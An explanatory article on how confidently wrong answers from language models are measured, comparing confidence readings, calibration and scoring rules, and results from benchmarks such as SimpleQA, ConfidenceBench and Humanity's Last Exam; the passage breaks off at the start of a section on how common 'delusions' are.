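# Confident Errors in Question Answering and the Measurement of Belief Strength

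## What a confident error is and how a model's confidence is read

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write equally fluent answers whether or not the answers are true. A confident error is a wrong answer given with high confidence. Confidence here means a number, from any source, for how likely the answer is to be correct, and it counts as high when it is above a threshold the tester has stated. Developers use these numbers to choose which answers a person should check, so a wrong answer with a high number tends to reach users unchecked.

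Suppose two models are each asked ten times which actor was the first to play James Bond on screen. The answer is Barry Nelson, who played Bond in a 1954 American television version of *Casino Royale*, but both models get it wrong every time. Model A answers David Niven four times, Sean Connery three times, Bob Holness twice and Roger Moore once. (A model's answer can change between attempts because it picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words.) Model B answers Sean Connery all ten times, sometimes adding that the film was *Dr. No*. Anyone who saw Model A's answers would distrust them because they vary so much, but Model B's are as consistent as those of a model that has the fact right.

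Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for errors like Model A's, where the answer is wrong and also arbitrary, because an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes it. They distinguish these from answers that are consistently wrong, for instance because the training text repeats a common misconception. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) instead uses "confabulation" for a question that a model gets wrong, without abstaining, under every rephrasing, which is much closer to Model B. "Hallucination", a looser term for a plausible false answer, covers both models' errors.

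An answer can be right or wrong, and the model can be sure or unsure of it. A hundred answers might fall like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Sure | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong | 10 | 20 |

With no filter, 30 answers in 100 are wrong. A filter that withholds every unsure answer removes 20 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Of the 70 answers left, 10 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 30% to about 14%. The filter cannot lower it further because the remaining errors are all confident, and it cannot separate them from the 60 confident right answers. A reader who knows that a filter is in place also has some reason to trust those 10 wrong answers more than before.

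### Three sets of questions

Most of the evidence comes from a few public sets of short factual questions. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered about 95,000 question-and-answer pairs, written by trivia enthusiasts, from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They designed it as a reading test with documents attached, but researchers who study confidence usually leave the documents out so that the model has to answer from what it learned in training.

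*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) contains real, anonymised queries to Google's search engine. For each of more than 300,000 queries, an annotator looked at a Wikipedia page from the top search results and marked a long and a short answer on it, or recorded that there was none.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions. The set includes only questions for which two people independently reached the same answer and at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was wrong. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so abstaining, for example by replying "I don't know", does not count as wrong.

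Because of that selection, a model's error rate on SimpleQA is a poor guide to its error rate on everyday questions. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) describe the two older sets as too easy to tell leading models apart. They also found near-duplicate questions and wrong reference answers in SimpleQA, and reduced it to a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

### Reading confidence from one answer

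A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. The token probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product over the answer's tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. If "Sean" has probability 0.61 and "Connery" has 0.99 after it, the answer "Sean Connery" has 0.60. The number costs nothing extra, since the model has computed it anyway, but the provider has to expose it, and for some closed models the provider does not.

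Token probability has several known faults as a measure of confidence. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks with every token, so long answers look less certain than short ones. Researchers often average the log probabilities over the answer's length instead, but in *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) saw little theoretical justification for this. The product also mixes doubt about the answer with doubt about its wording. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that at most steps in an answer one token has nearly all the probability, while at a few steps the probability is spread over several tokens. Those tokens may lead to different answers, or only to different spellings of one answer.

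The text before an answer also affects the probability a model gives it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LoRU*, had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answer the second step of two-step questions, then scored the same answer with and without the first step before it. The answer was more probable with the first step in 63.7% of 1,042 cases, and such shifts also occurred when the first step was false. Training may also raise these probabilities. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that ordinary training on text makes a model's probabilities match the frequencies in that text, whereas reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred outputs, keeps raising the probability of outputs that earned slightly more reward until they are nearly certain. Nearly all current models go through reinforcement learning last.

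Stated confidence is simpler to get, because the tester asks for an answer and a percentage in a single call and needs only the text. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, credit work from 2023 with showing that stated confidence can beat token probability for models trained to follow instructions. But the percentage is generated text, and nothing forces it to correspond to the model's accuracy or anything else. Wei and colleagues found that the OpenAI models of 2024 consistently overstated their confidence on SimpleQA, although answers with higher percentages were more often right.

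P(True) measures a model's confidence in an answer by asking the model whether that answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled an answer from the model, then showed it the question with that answer as the "proposed answer". They asked whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false, and read off the probability of "(A)". This requires two calls and, in its original form, access to token probabilities. Xie and colleagues use a leaner version that requires only one more token. They ask whether the answer is correct and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

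In the 2022 experiments, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding twenty worked examples largely fixed this. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. The basic difficulty remains that the model is evaluating an answer it already gave enough probability to generate. If a false association from training produced "Sean Connery" in the first call, the same association is still present in the second.

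Whether an error counts as confident can also depend on how the tester words the request for a confidence figure. Meyer and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they had the model report P(True) in a second call. They then kept each answer fixed and asked for the figure again in two equivalent ways. One asked how likely the answer was to be *incorrect*, and they subtracted the result from one. Depending on the model and the wording, 4% to 9% of answers moved from one side of a 0.8 threshold to the other.

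### Reading confidence from repeated answers

A tester can measure consistency by asking a model the same question several times and taking the share of answers that agree. This method doesn't use the model's own report of its confidence and works on any model, but five or ten answers take five or ten times as much computation as one. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and found that, for every model they tested, more frequent answers were more often correct. For o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, an answer's frequency roughly equalled its chance of being correct.

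Model B is the obvious counterexample. Meyer and colleagues found real counterexamples when they put 99 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and sampled three more answers to each question. All three agreed with the original wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

Consistency can also be misleadingly low when a question has more than one right answer. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) give the example of naming an over-the-counter drug for a headache in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. Eighteen of twenty replies are right, but they are split between acetaminophen and ibuprofen, so consistency is only 0.3. If acetaminophen were the only right answer, eighteen right replies out of twenty would give a consistency of 0.9.

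Semantic entropy is a more careful version of the same idea, and it takes the whole spread of answers into account. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further the year after. The procedure has three steps. The tester samples a number of answers, ten in the 2024 work. A language model then sorts them by meaning: two answers go into one group if, given the question, each implies the other. Finally the tester adds up the probability in each group $c$ and computes the entropy over groups,

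$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

which is zero when all the answers mean the same and grows as they scatter. Where token probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group can stand in for $p(c)$, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

Semantic entropy differs from plain entropy over strings of words because it groups answers by meaning. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Entropy over the three strings is 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Grouping the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33. Grouping can also go wrong. In one case from 2024, the sorting model put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into different groups, so a harmless difference in precision was counted as uncertainty.

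Ten identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address models that are confidently wrong, and later work gives some idea of how many errors that leaves out. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten runs. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of unanimous answers are wrong. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of errors and the second is a share of unanimous answers. A tester's choice of temperature can also inadvertently make a model appear more certain. *HACK* (2025) found that more of the Mistral models' hallucinations counted as certain when the temperature was lowered from 1 to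 0.5.

### The five readings on one question

The five methods might return these numbers for the Bond question. Consistency and semantic entropy follow from the ten answers above, and the other numbers are invented.

| Reading | Extra cost | Access needed | Model A, "David Niven" | Model B, "Sean Connery" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | Token probabilities | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | A few words | Text | 0.85 | 0.90 |
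| P(True) | One call | Token probabilities | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Consistency | Nine calls | Text | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Semantic entropy (0 = no spread) | Nine calls and the sorting | Text | 1.28 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.8, Model B's answer is a confident error by stated confidence and by consistency, and its semantic entropy is the lowest possible. It is not a confident error by token probability, because some of the probability went to other wordings, such as "It was Sean Connery". It is not one by P(True) either. Model A's answer is a confident error by stated confidence, even though its other nine answers give good reason to distrust it. A count of confident errors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure of confidence was used.

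Different ways of measuring confidence can give very different results for the same model. Wang and colleagues tested 15 of them on Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model. On questions with a single right answer, the model was correct 48% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 95%, its average P(True) was 79% and its average consistency was 51%.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In a calibrated model, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination, a separate property, is whether the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values.

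Suppose a model answers six questions. Its four right answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and its two wrong answers have 0.85 and 0.40. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Here the right answer has higher confidence in six of the eight possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A perfect score is 1, and random confidences would score 0.5 on average.

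Halving all six confidences leaves AUROC at 0.75 because the order has not changed, but it makes calibration much worse. The model is still right two times in three, while its average confidence is now 0.375. Conversely, a model that gave every answer 67% confidence and got two thirds of them right would have perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, and its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

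Measured results also show that a model can have fairly good discrimination but poor calibration. Xie and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA with the yes-or-no check, although confidence and accuracy differed by about 26 percentage points on average. This average gap is the calibration error, while the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. Simple rescaling can often correct this kind of gap, but it cannot change how the answers are ranked.

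A system that may decline to answer can be judged by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If the model in the example answers only when its confidence is above 0.7, it answers four of the six questions and gets one wrong, so its coverage is 67% and its selective risk is 25%. Raising the cut-off to 0.88 removes the confident error at 0.85 and lowers selective risk to zero, but it also removes a correct answer at 0.80 and lowers coverage to 33%. The filter applied earlier to a hundred answers had 70% coverage and 14% selective risk.

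A well-calibrated model still makes confident errors. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a thousand answers at 90% confidence, about a hundred will be wrong, and with a threshold of 0.8 all of those are confident errors. Good calibration makes it possible to estimate the number of such errors in advance.

### How the readings compare

In 2024 semantic entropy looked like the best of these methods. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for it, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping answers by meaning. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, and they noted that P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

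Two comparisons from 2026 point in opposite directions. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) put questions about tables to Llama-3.3-70B, while Meyer and colleagues used the 99 trivia questions described above. The AUROCs were:

| Model and task | Stated confidence | P(True) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, questions about tables | 0.522 | 0.568 | 0.752 |
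| DeepSeek Flash, TriviaQA | 0.956 | 0.920 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, TriviaQA | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.790 |

On tables, asking the model how confident it was did barely better than chance, while repeating the question worked. On trivia, asking was the best method and repetition was the worst. Newer models may have become better at reporting their own confidence, but the task and the amount of repetition also changed. Agreement with three further answers can take only four values, which produces many ties and lowers AUROC. The trivia figures also rest on nine errors from one model and eight from the other, so a few different questions could change them considerably.

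The best-supported pattern is that plain token entropy does badly. In *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), semantic entropy and P(True) generally beat it on models that take audio as input. The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of method. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.54 on another with the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

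## How ConfidenceBench scores the probabilities that models state

ConfidenceBench is a private set of 200 multiple-choice questions that tests whether the probabilities language models state match how often their answers are right. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on it and ranked them by both Brier score and accuracy. The choice of score matters because two models with the same accuracy can have very different Brier scores.

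### Scoring a stated probability

Let $p_i$ be the probability a model states for its answer to question $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To get the expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts the $n$ answers into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width. Each bin $b$ has an average stated probability $\bar p_b$ and a share of right answers $\bar y_b$. The ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

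$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b\rvert$$

The result depends on the choice of bins. Answers with stated probabilities of 81% and 89% fall into the same bin, so overconfidence in some answers can cancel underconfidence in others.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

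The logarithmic score, or log loss, is

$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, but they differ most on very confident errors. A wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81 to the Brier sum, and one at 99% adds only slightly more, 0.98. The same two errors add 2.3 and 4.6 to the logarithmic sum, and a wrong answer at 100% makes that sum infinite. Models sometimes state 100%, so a tester who uses the logarithmic score has to cap the probabilities, and the cap affects the result.

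Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets its best expected score by stating its true probability of being right. Suppose that probability is $p$ and the model states $q$. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the probability the model states, and the second is zero only when $q=p$. The expected logarithmic score has the slope $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$, so its minimum is also at $q=p$.

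Some reasonable-looking scores don't have this property. If the penalty were the distance between $q$ and the outcome, without the square, a model with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% and only 0.40 for saying 100%, so it would score better on average by exaggerating its confidence. ECE isn't proper either, because a model can get a perfect score of zero by stating its overall accuracy for every answer.

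### Three models with the same accuracy

Three invented models, A, B and C, each answer 100 questions and get 80 right (A and B are not the models in the Bond example). A assigns every answer an 80% probability of being correct. B assigns 95% to 80 answers, 78 of which are correct, and 20% to the other 20, 2 of which are correct. C assigns 99% to every answer.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
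| ECE | 0 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.196 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Errors above 90% confidence | 0 | 2 | 20 |

A has the best ECE, but only B's stated probabilities help a user choose which answers to check, because 18 of B's 20 errors are among its 20 low-confidence answers. B's ECE is slightly worse only because its stated probabilities are a little too low for high-confidence answers (95% stated, 97.5% correct) and a little too high for low-confidence ones (20% stated, 10% correct).

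B also has the best Brier score. A and C are fairly close at 0.16 and 0.196, even though C was 99% confident in all of its errors. The logarithmic score separates them much more, while AUROC doesn't separate them at all because neither model ranks its answers by confidence.

C stands out in the last row, but A's zero means little because A never states more than 80%. With a threshold of 70%, A would have 20 confident errors and B would still have two. Any model can bring this count to zero by never stating a high probability, so the count should be reported with a proper score.

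If all answers in a group have the same stated probability, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts, where $a$ is the overall accuracy:

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) + \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar p_b-\bar y_b)^2 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar y_b - a)^2$$

The first part of the Brier score is what a model would score if it always stated its own accuracy as its confidence. The second part adds a penalty for calibration gaps, and the third subtracts a reward for separating likely right answers from likely wrong ones. For B this gives 0.16 + 0.0025 − 0.1225 = 0.04. For C the reward is zero, so the score is 0.16 + 0.0361 = 0.1961. Because the first part depends only on accuracy, a model that is right 83% of the time starts with a lower score than one that is right 60% of the time, before the other two parts are counted.

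### What ConfidenceBench found

The first author of ConfidenceBench wrote all 200 questions by hand, 50 in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning: where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table.
- Precise arithmetic, in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Word lookup: for example, the fifth word of a given chapter of a Harry Potter book.
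- "Unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues prompted each model for a letter from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Each model answered the whole set three times. They counted refusals and replies with no readable answer as random guesses at 25%, since leaving them out would favour models that refuse hard questions. Most refusals were on word-lookup questions, where some models declined to reproduce copyrighted text. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, refused 18.7% of all questions.

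The baseline is a guesser that picks at random and always states a probability of 25%. It scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. The last column below gives $a(1-a)$ for each published accuracy $a$.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
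| *Human tester* | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
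| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration diverge substantially, and point out that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. That is a thin basis. Claude Opus 4.6 leads it only before rounding, and both scores varied from run to run by more than the difference. Across the 15 models the two rankings are in fact very similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.91. The largest moves are three places: Claude Opus 4.5 is sixth by accuracy and ninth by Brier score, while GPT-5 Nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each climb three. Some of this agreement is built in, since accuracy is part of the Brier score.

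The last column is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. Opus 4.6 improves on its constant-confidence score by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.040, so Opus 4.6's stated probabilities carry more information about which answers are right. Gemini makes up the difference by answering more questions correctly.

Five models score worse than the random guesser: Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This sounds more damning than it is. A guesser with four options is wrong three times in four, which makes its results fairly predictable, and a low stated probability costs it little. A perfectly calibrated model that was right 58% of the time and always said 58% would score 0.244 and also lose to the guesser. Of the five, only Flash-Lite does far worse than it would have by stating its own accuracy throughout. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash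 do somewhat better than that. (The comparison is a little harsh on the models, which don't know their accuracy on the test in advance.)

Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated probabilities lie either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they have little relation to whether the answer is right. The model was among Google's newest in the test but did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Within each generation, though, the larger model had the better Brier score. More reasoning also seemed to help, as GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low effort to about 0.12 at the standard and high settings.

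On the unknowable questions, the models tended to give a probability of 25% but were right far more often than one time in four. That shouldn't happen if the facts were really unknowable, so the answer options may have contained clues. Outsiders can't check this because the questions are private. The human tester, a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, got 28% of the unknowable questions right. Because only one person was tested, the result that two models beat "the human baseline" by 0.002 shouldn't be given much weight.

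### A score for deciding when to use an answer

People often want a probability so they can decide whether to use an answer. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) bases its Behavioral Alignment Score on that decision. For a given threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, which is 1 point at $t=0.5$ and 9 points at $t=0.9$. Under this scoring, an answer is worth using only if its chance of being right is at least $t$. The score assumes that the user trusts the stated confidence $s$ and uses the answer whenever $s \ge t$.

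Different users have different values of $t$, so the score averages over all of them from 0 to 1. The average has a simple form:

$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right}\\ s+\ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A higher score is better here. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is $s+(1-p)\ln(1-s)$, which is highest at $s=p$. The score is therefore proper in the same sense as the other two. The three invented models would score 0.48, 0.70 and 0.07. Always abstaining scores 0, so a user who trusted C's 99% would gain almost nothing over one who ignored it.

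Wu and colleagues tested 12 models. All 12 had positive scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and negative scores on SimpleQA, where they ranged from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. A user who relied on the models' stated confidence to decide when to use a SimpleQA answer would therefore have done better, averaged over all values of $t$, by never using one.

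ECE also fails to distinguish two real models on SimpleQA. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had ECEs of 68.1% and 68.8%, almost the same accuracy, and nearly the same selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, but their Behavioral Alignment Scores were −2.97 and −1.26. More of Llama's wrong answers came with confidence very close to 100%, where the logarithmic penalty is severe.

The logarithmic score would have shown this too. Wu and colleagues found that the two scores were highly correlated across their models and tasks, since both depend mostly on very confident errors. They differ on excessive caution. A right answer stated at 1% receives a penalty of 4.6 under the logarithmic score, while under the Behavioral Alignment Score it earns 0.01 points instead of 1. Today's models are rarely too cautious, so for them the new score's main advantage is that zero has a practical meaning.

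Wu and colleagues used some SimpleQA questions to measure how often each model was right at each level of stated confidence, then adjusted its stated confidence on other questions to match. This cut Llama's ECE from 68.1% to 1.5% and raised its Behavioral Alignment Score from −2.97 to 0.02. Llama was right on 19.4% of SimpleQA questions, and a model with that accuracy that stated 19.4% confidence every time would also score 0.02. Recalibration removed Llama's false certainty, but the adjusted figures hardly help anyone choose between its answers.

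### Stated confidence on harder tests

Hard multiple-choice questions produce some of the largest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited small open models under several wordings of each question. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were right between 16% and 29% of the time. Their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the probability they gave to the letter they chose.

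For four of the five models, the ECE equals the average excess of confidence over accuracy, to within rounding error. ECE counts the size of each bin's gap regardless of direction, so the two can match only if these models were overconfident at nearly every level of confidence they stated. On the audit's four easier tests, this pattern mostly disappeared, and stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability.

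The audit also shows how much the tester's choices affect an ECE. Testers commonly either use the probability of a chosen letter as it stands or divide it by the total probability of all the valid letters, and papers report both under the same name. Switching between the two methods changed the ECE by 0.149 on average across 125 combinations of model, test and wording. In one case, it changed the ECE from 0.891 to 0.066.

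Humanity's Last Exam is a better-known source of calibration figures. It has 2,500 questions at expert level, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, and the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created it. As *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains, the model gives an answer together with a confidence from 0% to 100%. The reported error is a root-mean-square version of ECE:

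$$\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar p_b-\bar y_b)^2}$$

It gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, and it is never smaller than ECE on the same bins. For the invented Model B, it would be 0.05 instead of 0.04.

The figures for GPT-4o through GPT-5 come from that paper. The newest figures come from Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, as of December 2026. The Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 figures come from Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, as of May. For comparison, the last column shows 100 minus each model's accuracy, which is about the error the model would have if it always gave 100% as its probability.

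| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if it always said 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| Second on the leaderboard, December 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 54 |
| First on the leaderboard, December 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |

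The error of the most accurate model has fallen from 89 to 39. Much of the fall comes from higher accuracy, which leaves less room for overconfidence. GPT-4o's error was 92% of what it would have been with 100% confidence in every answer, and the current leader's is still about 86%. The second-place model is an exception. Its error of 20 is the lowest on the leaderboard, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with almost the same accuracy, has an error of 51, close to what 100% confidence in every answer would produce.

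Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, where its ECE was below 9%. DeepSeek-R1's calibration also varied between question sets in Wu and colleagues' tests, with an ECE of 2.6% on MedQA and 52.7% on SimpleQA. A model's good calibration on one set of questions is evidently a poor guide to its calibration on another.

Part of the difference comes from how testers chose the questions. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could submit a question only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets some of the answers it gives with 90% confidence wrong, and a test made up of only those questions would give it a calibration error of 90 points. Later models were not used to select the questions, but they probably share some of the earlier models' misconceptions, so their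 calibration errors on the exam probably overstate their overconfidence on ordinary questions. This matters for safety rankings such as the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, which includes miscalibration on the exam as one of six tests, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*.

### How much the prompt determines the number

All these results depend on the percentages that models write when asked. ffrench-Constant and colleagues concede that these may partly reflect the wording of the prompt or the model's training to follow instructions, rather than its underlying uncertainty. For example, their prompt names 25 as the number for a random guess, and the models tended to give 25 on the unknowable questions.

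Other experiments confirm that the wording of the prompt matters. Wu and colleagues compared their usual prompt on SimpleQA with one that asked for three candidate answers and a probability for each, then used the most likely answer. All five models they tried scored better with the second prompt, and Llama's score rose from −2.97 to −0.25. The new prompt alone gave Llama most of the improvement that recalibration did. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for confidence first as a decimal and then as a percentage. Four of their five models shifted by less than 10 points. The fifth, Llama-3.2-3B, stated confidence 60 points above its accuracy with decimals and 32 points above with percentages, but the second figure comes from only one wording of the questions because too few replies to the other wordings contained a readable number.

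Unreadable replies can distort a result without anyone noticing. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked Mistral-7B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, one wording of the task produced a usable confidence figure in only 0.2% of replies, while three others produced one in at least 94%. They left out combinations with too many unreadable replies, whereas ConfidenceBench fills such gaps with guesses at 25%, and either policy affects the final score.

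The objection is therefore right about the level of stated confidence, but it applies less to how models rank their answers by confidence. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of prompts, ECE changed considerably while accuracy and average selective risk stayed about the same, so the models ranked their answers in roughly the same order but gave them different probabilities. A calibration score from one prompt is best read as a measurement of the model together with that prompt, which is still what a user of that prompt needs to know. For claims about the model itself, Karmakar and Chatterjee's advice to repeat the test with at least two different wordings seems a sensible minimum. Their data still showed overconfidence when the wording changed, but the exact amount was different.

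A calibration score can't show whether the stated number reflects anything inside the model. A model could be well calibrated just because it has learned to state "70%" for certain kinds of question. A further test is whether confidence affects what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measures a model's confidence in its chosen answers in one phase and lets it abstain in another. It then predicts abstention from confidence and from the question's difficulty, estimated as the model's average accuracy when the options appear in different orders. If the model abstained only because some questions are hard in general, confidence would add nothing to the prediction. According to the summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), confidence did predict abstention and, in one model, caused it. The same paper also cites earlier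 evidence that a model's internal activity contains information about its errors beyond what it reports when asked.

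## "Delusions": wrong answers held more firmly than the average right one

Measures of confidence can give very different numbers for the same model, so no single threshold for confident errors suits them all. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the mean confidence of the model's right answers as the threshold, computed separately for each model, dataset and measure. They call a wrong answer above the threshold a delusion and one below it an ordinary hallucination. The word "delusion" comes from psychiatry, where it means a clearly false belief held with extraordinary conviction.

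Ten invented answers show how the rule works:

| Confidence | Result | Rank score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 1.0 |
| 0.97 | Wrong | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | Right | 0.8 |
| 0.92 | Right | 0.7 |
| 0.90 | Right | 0.6 |
| 0.88 | Wrong | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | Right | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 0.3 |
| 0.55 | Right | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 0.1 |

The six right answers have a mean confidence of 0.85, so the wrong answers at 0.97 and 0.88 are delusions. Xu and colleagues report delusions as a share of errors, here 50% (two of four), and as a share of all questions, here 20% (two of ten). The first ratio is the share of errors that a confidence filter set at 0.85 would miss, and the second is how often a user would meet a delusion. Reducing errors of every kind lowers the second ratio but not necessarily the first.

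Xu and colleagues also repeat the count with ranks. They order all the answers, right and wrong, by confidence and use each answer's position as its score, as in the last column. The right answers now average 0.62, and only the error with confidence 0.97 scores above that. The error with confidence 0.88 no longer counts because the right answer at 0.55, which lowered the raw mean a lot, is only second from the bottom in the ranking. Ranks also give a rough baseline. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness and there were no ties, about half of all errors would rank above the average right answer.

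### How common delusions are

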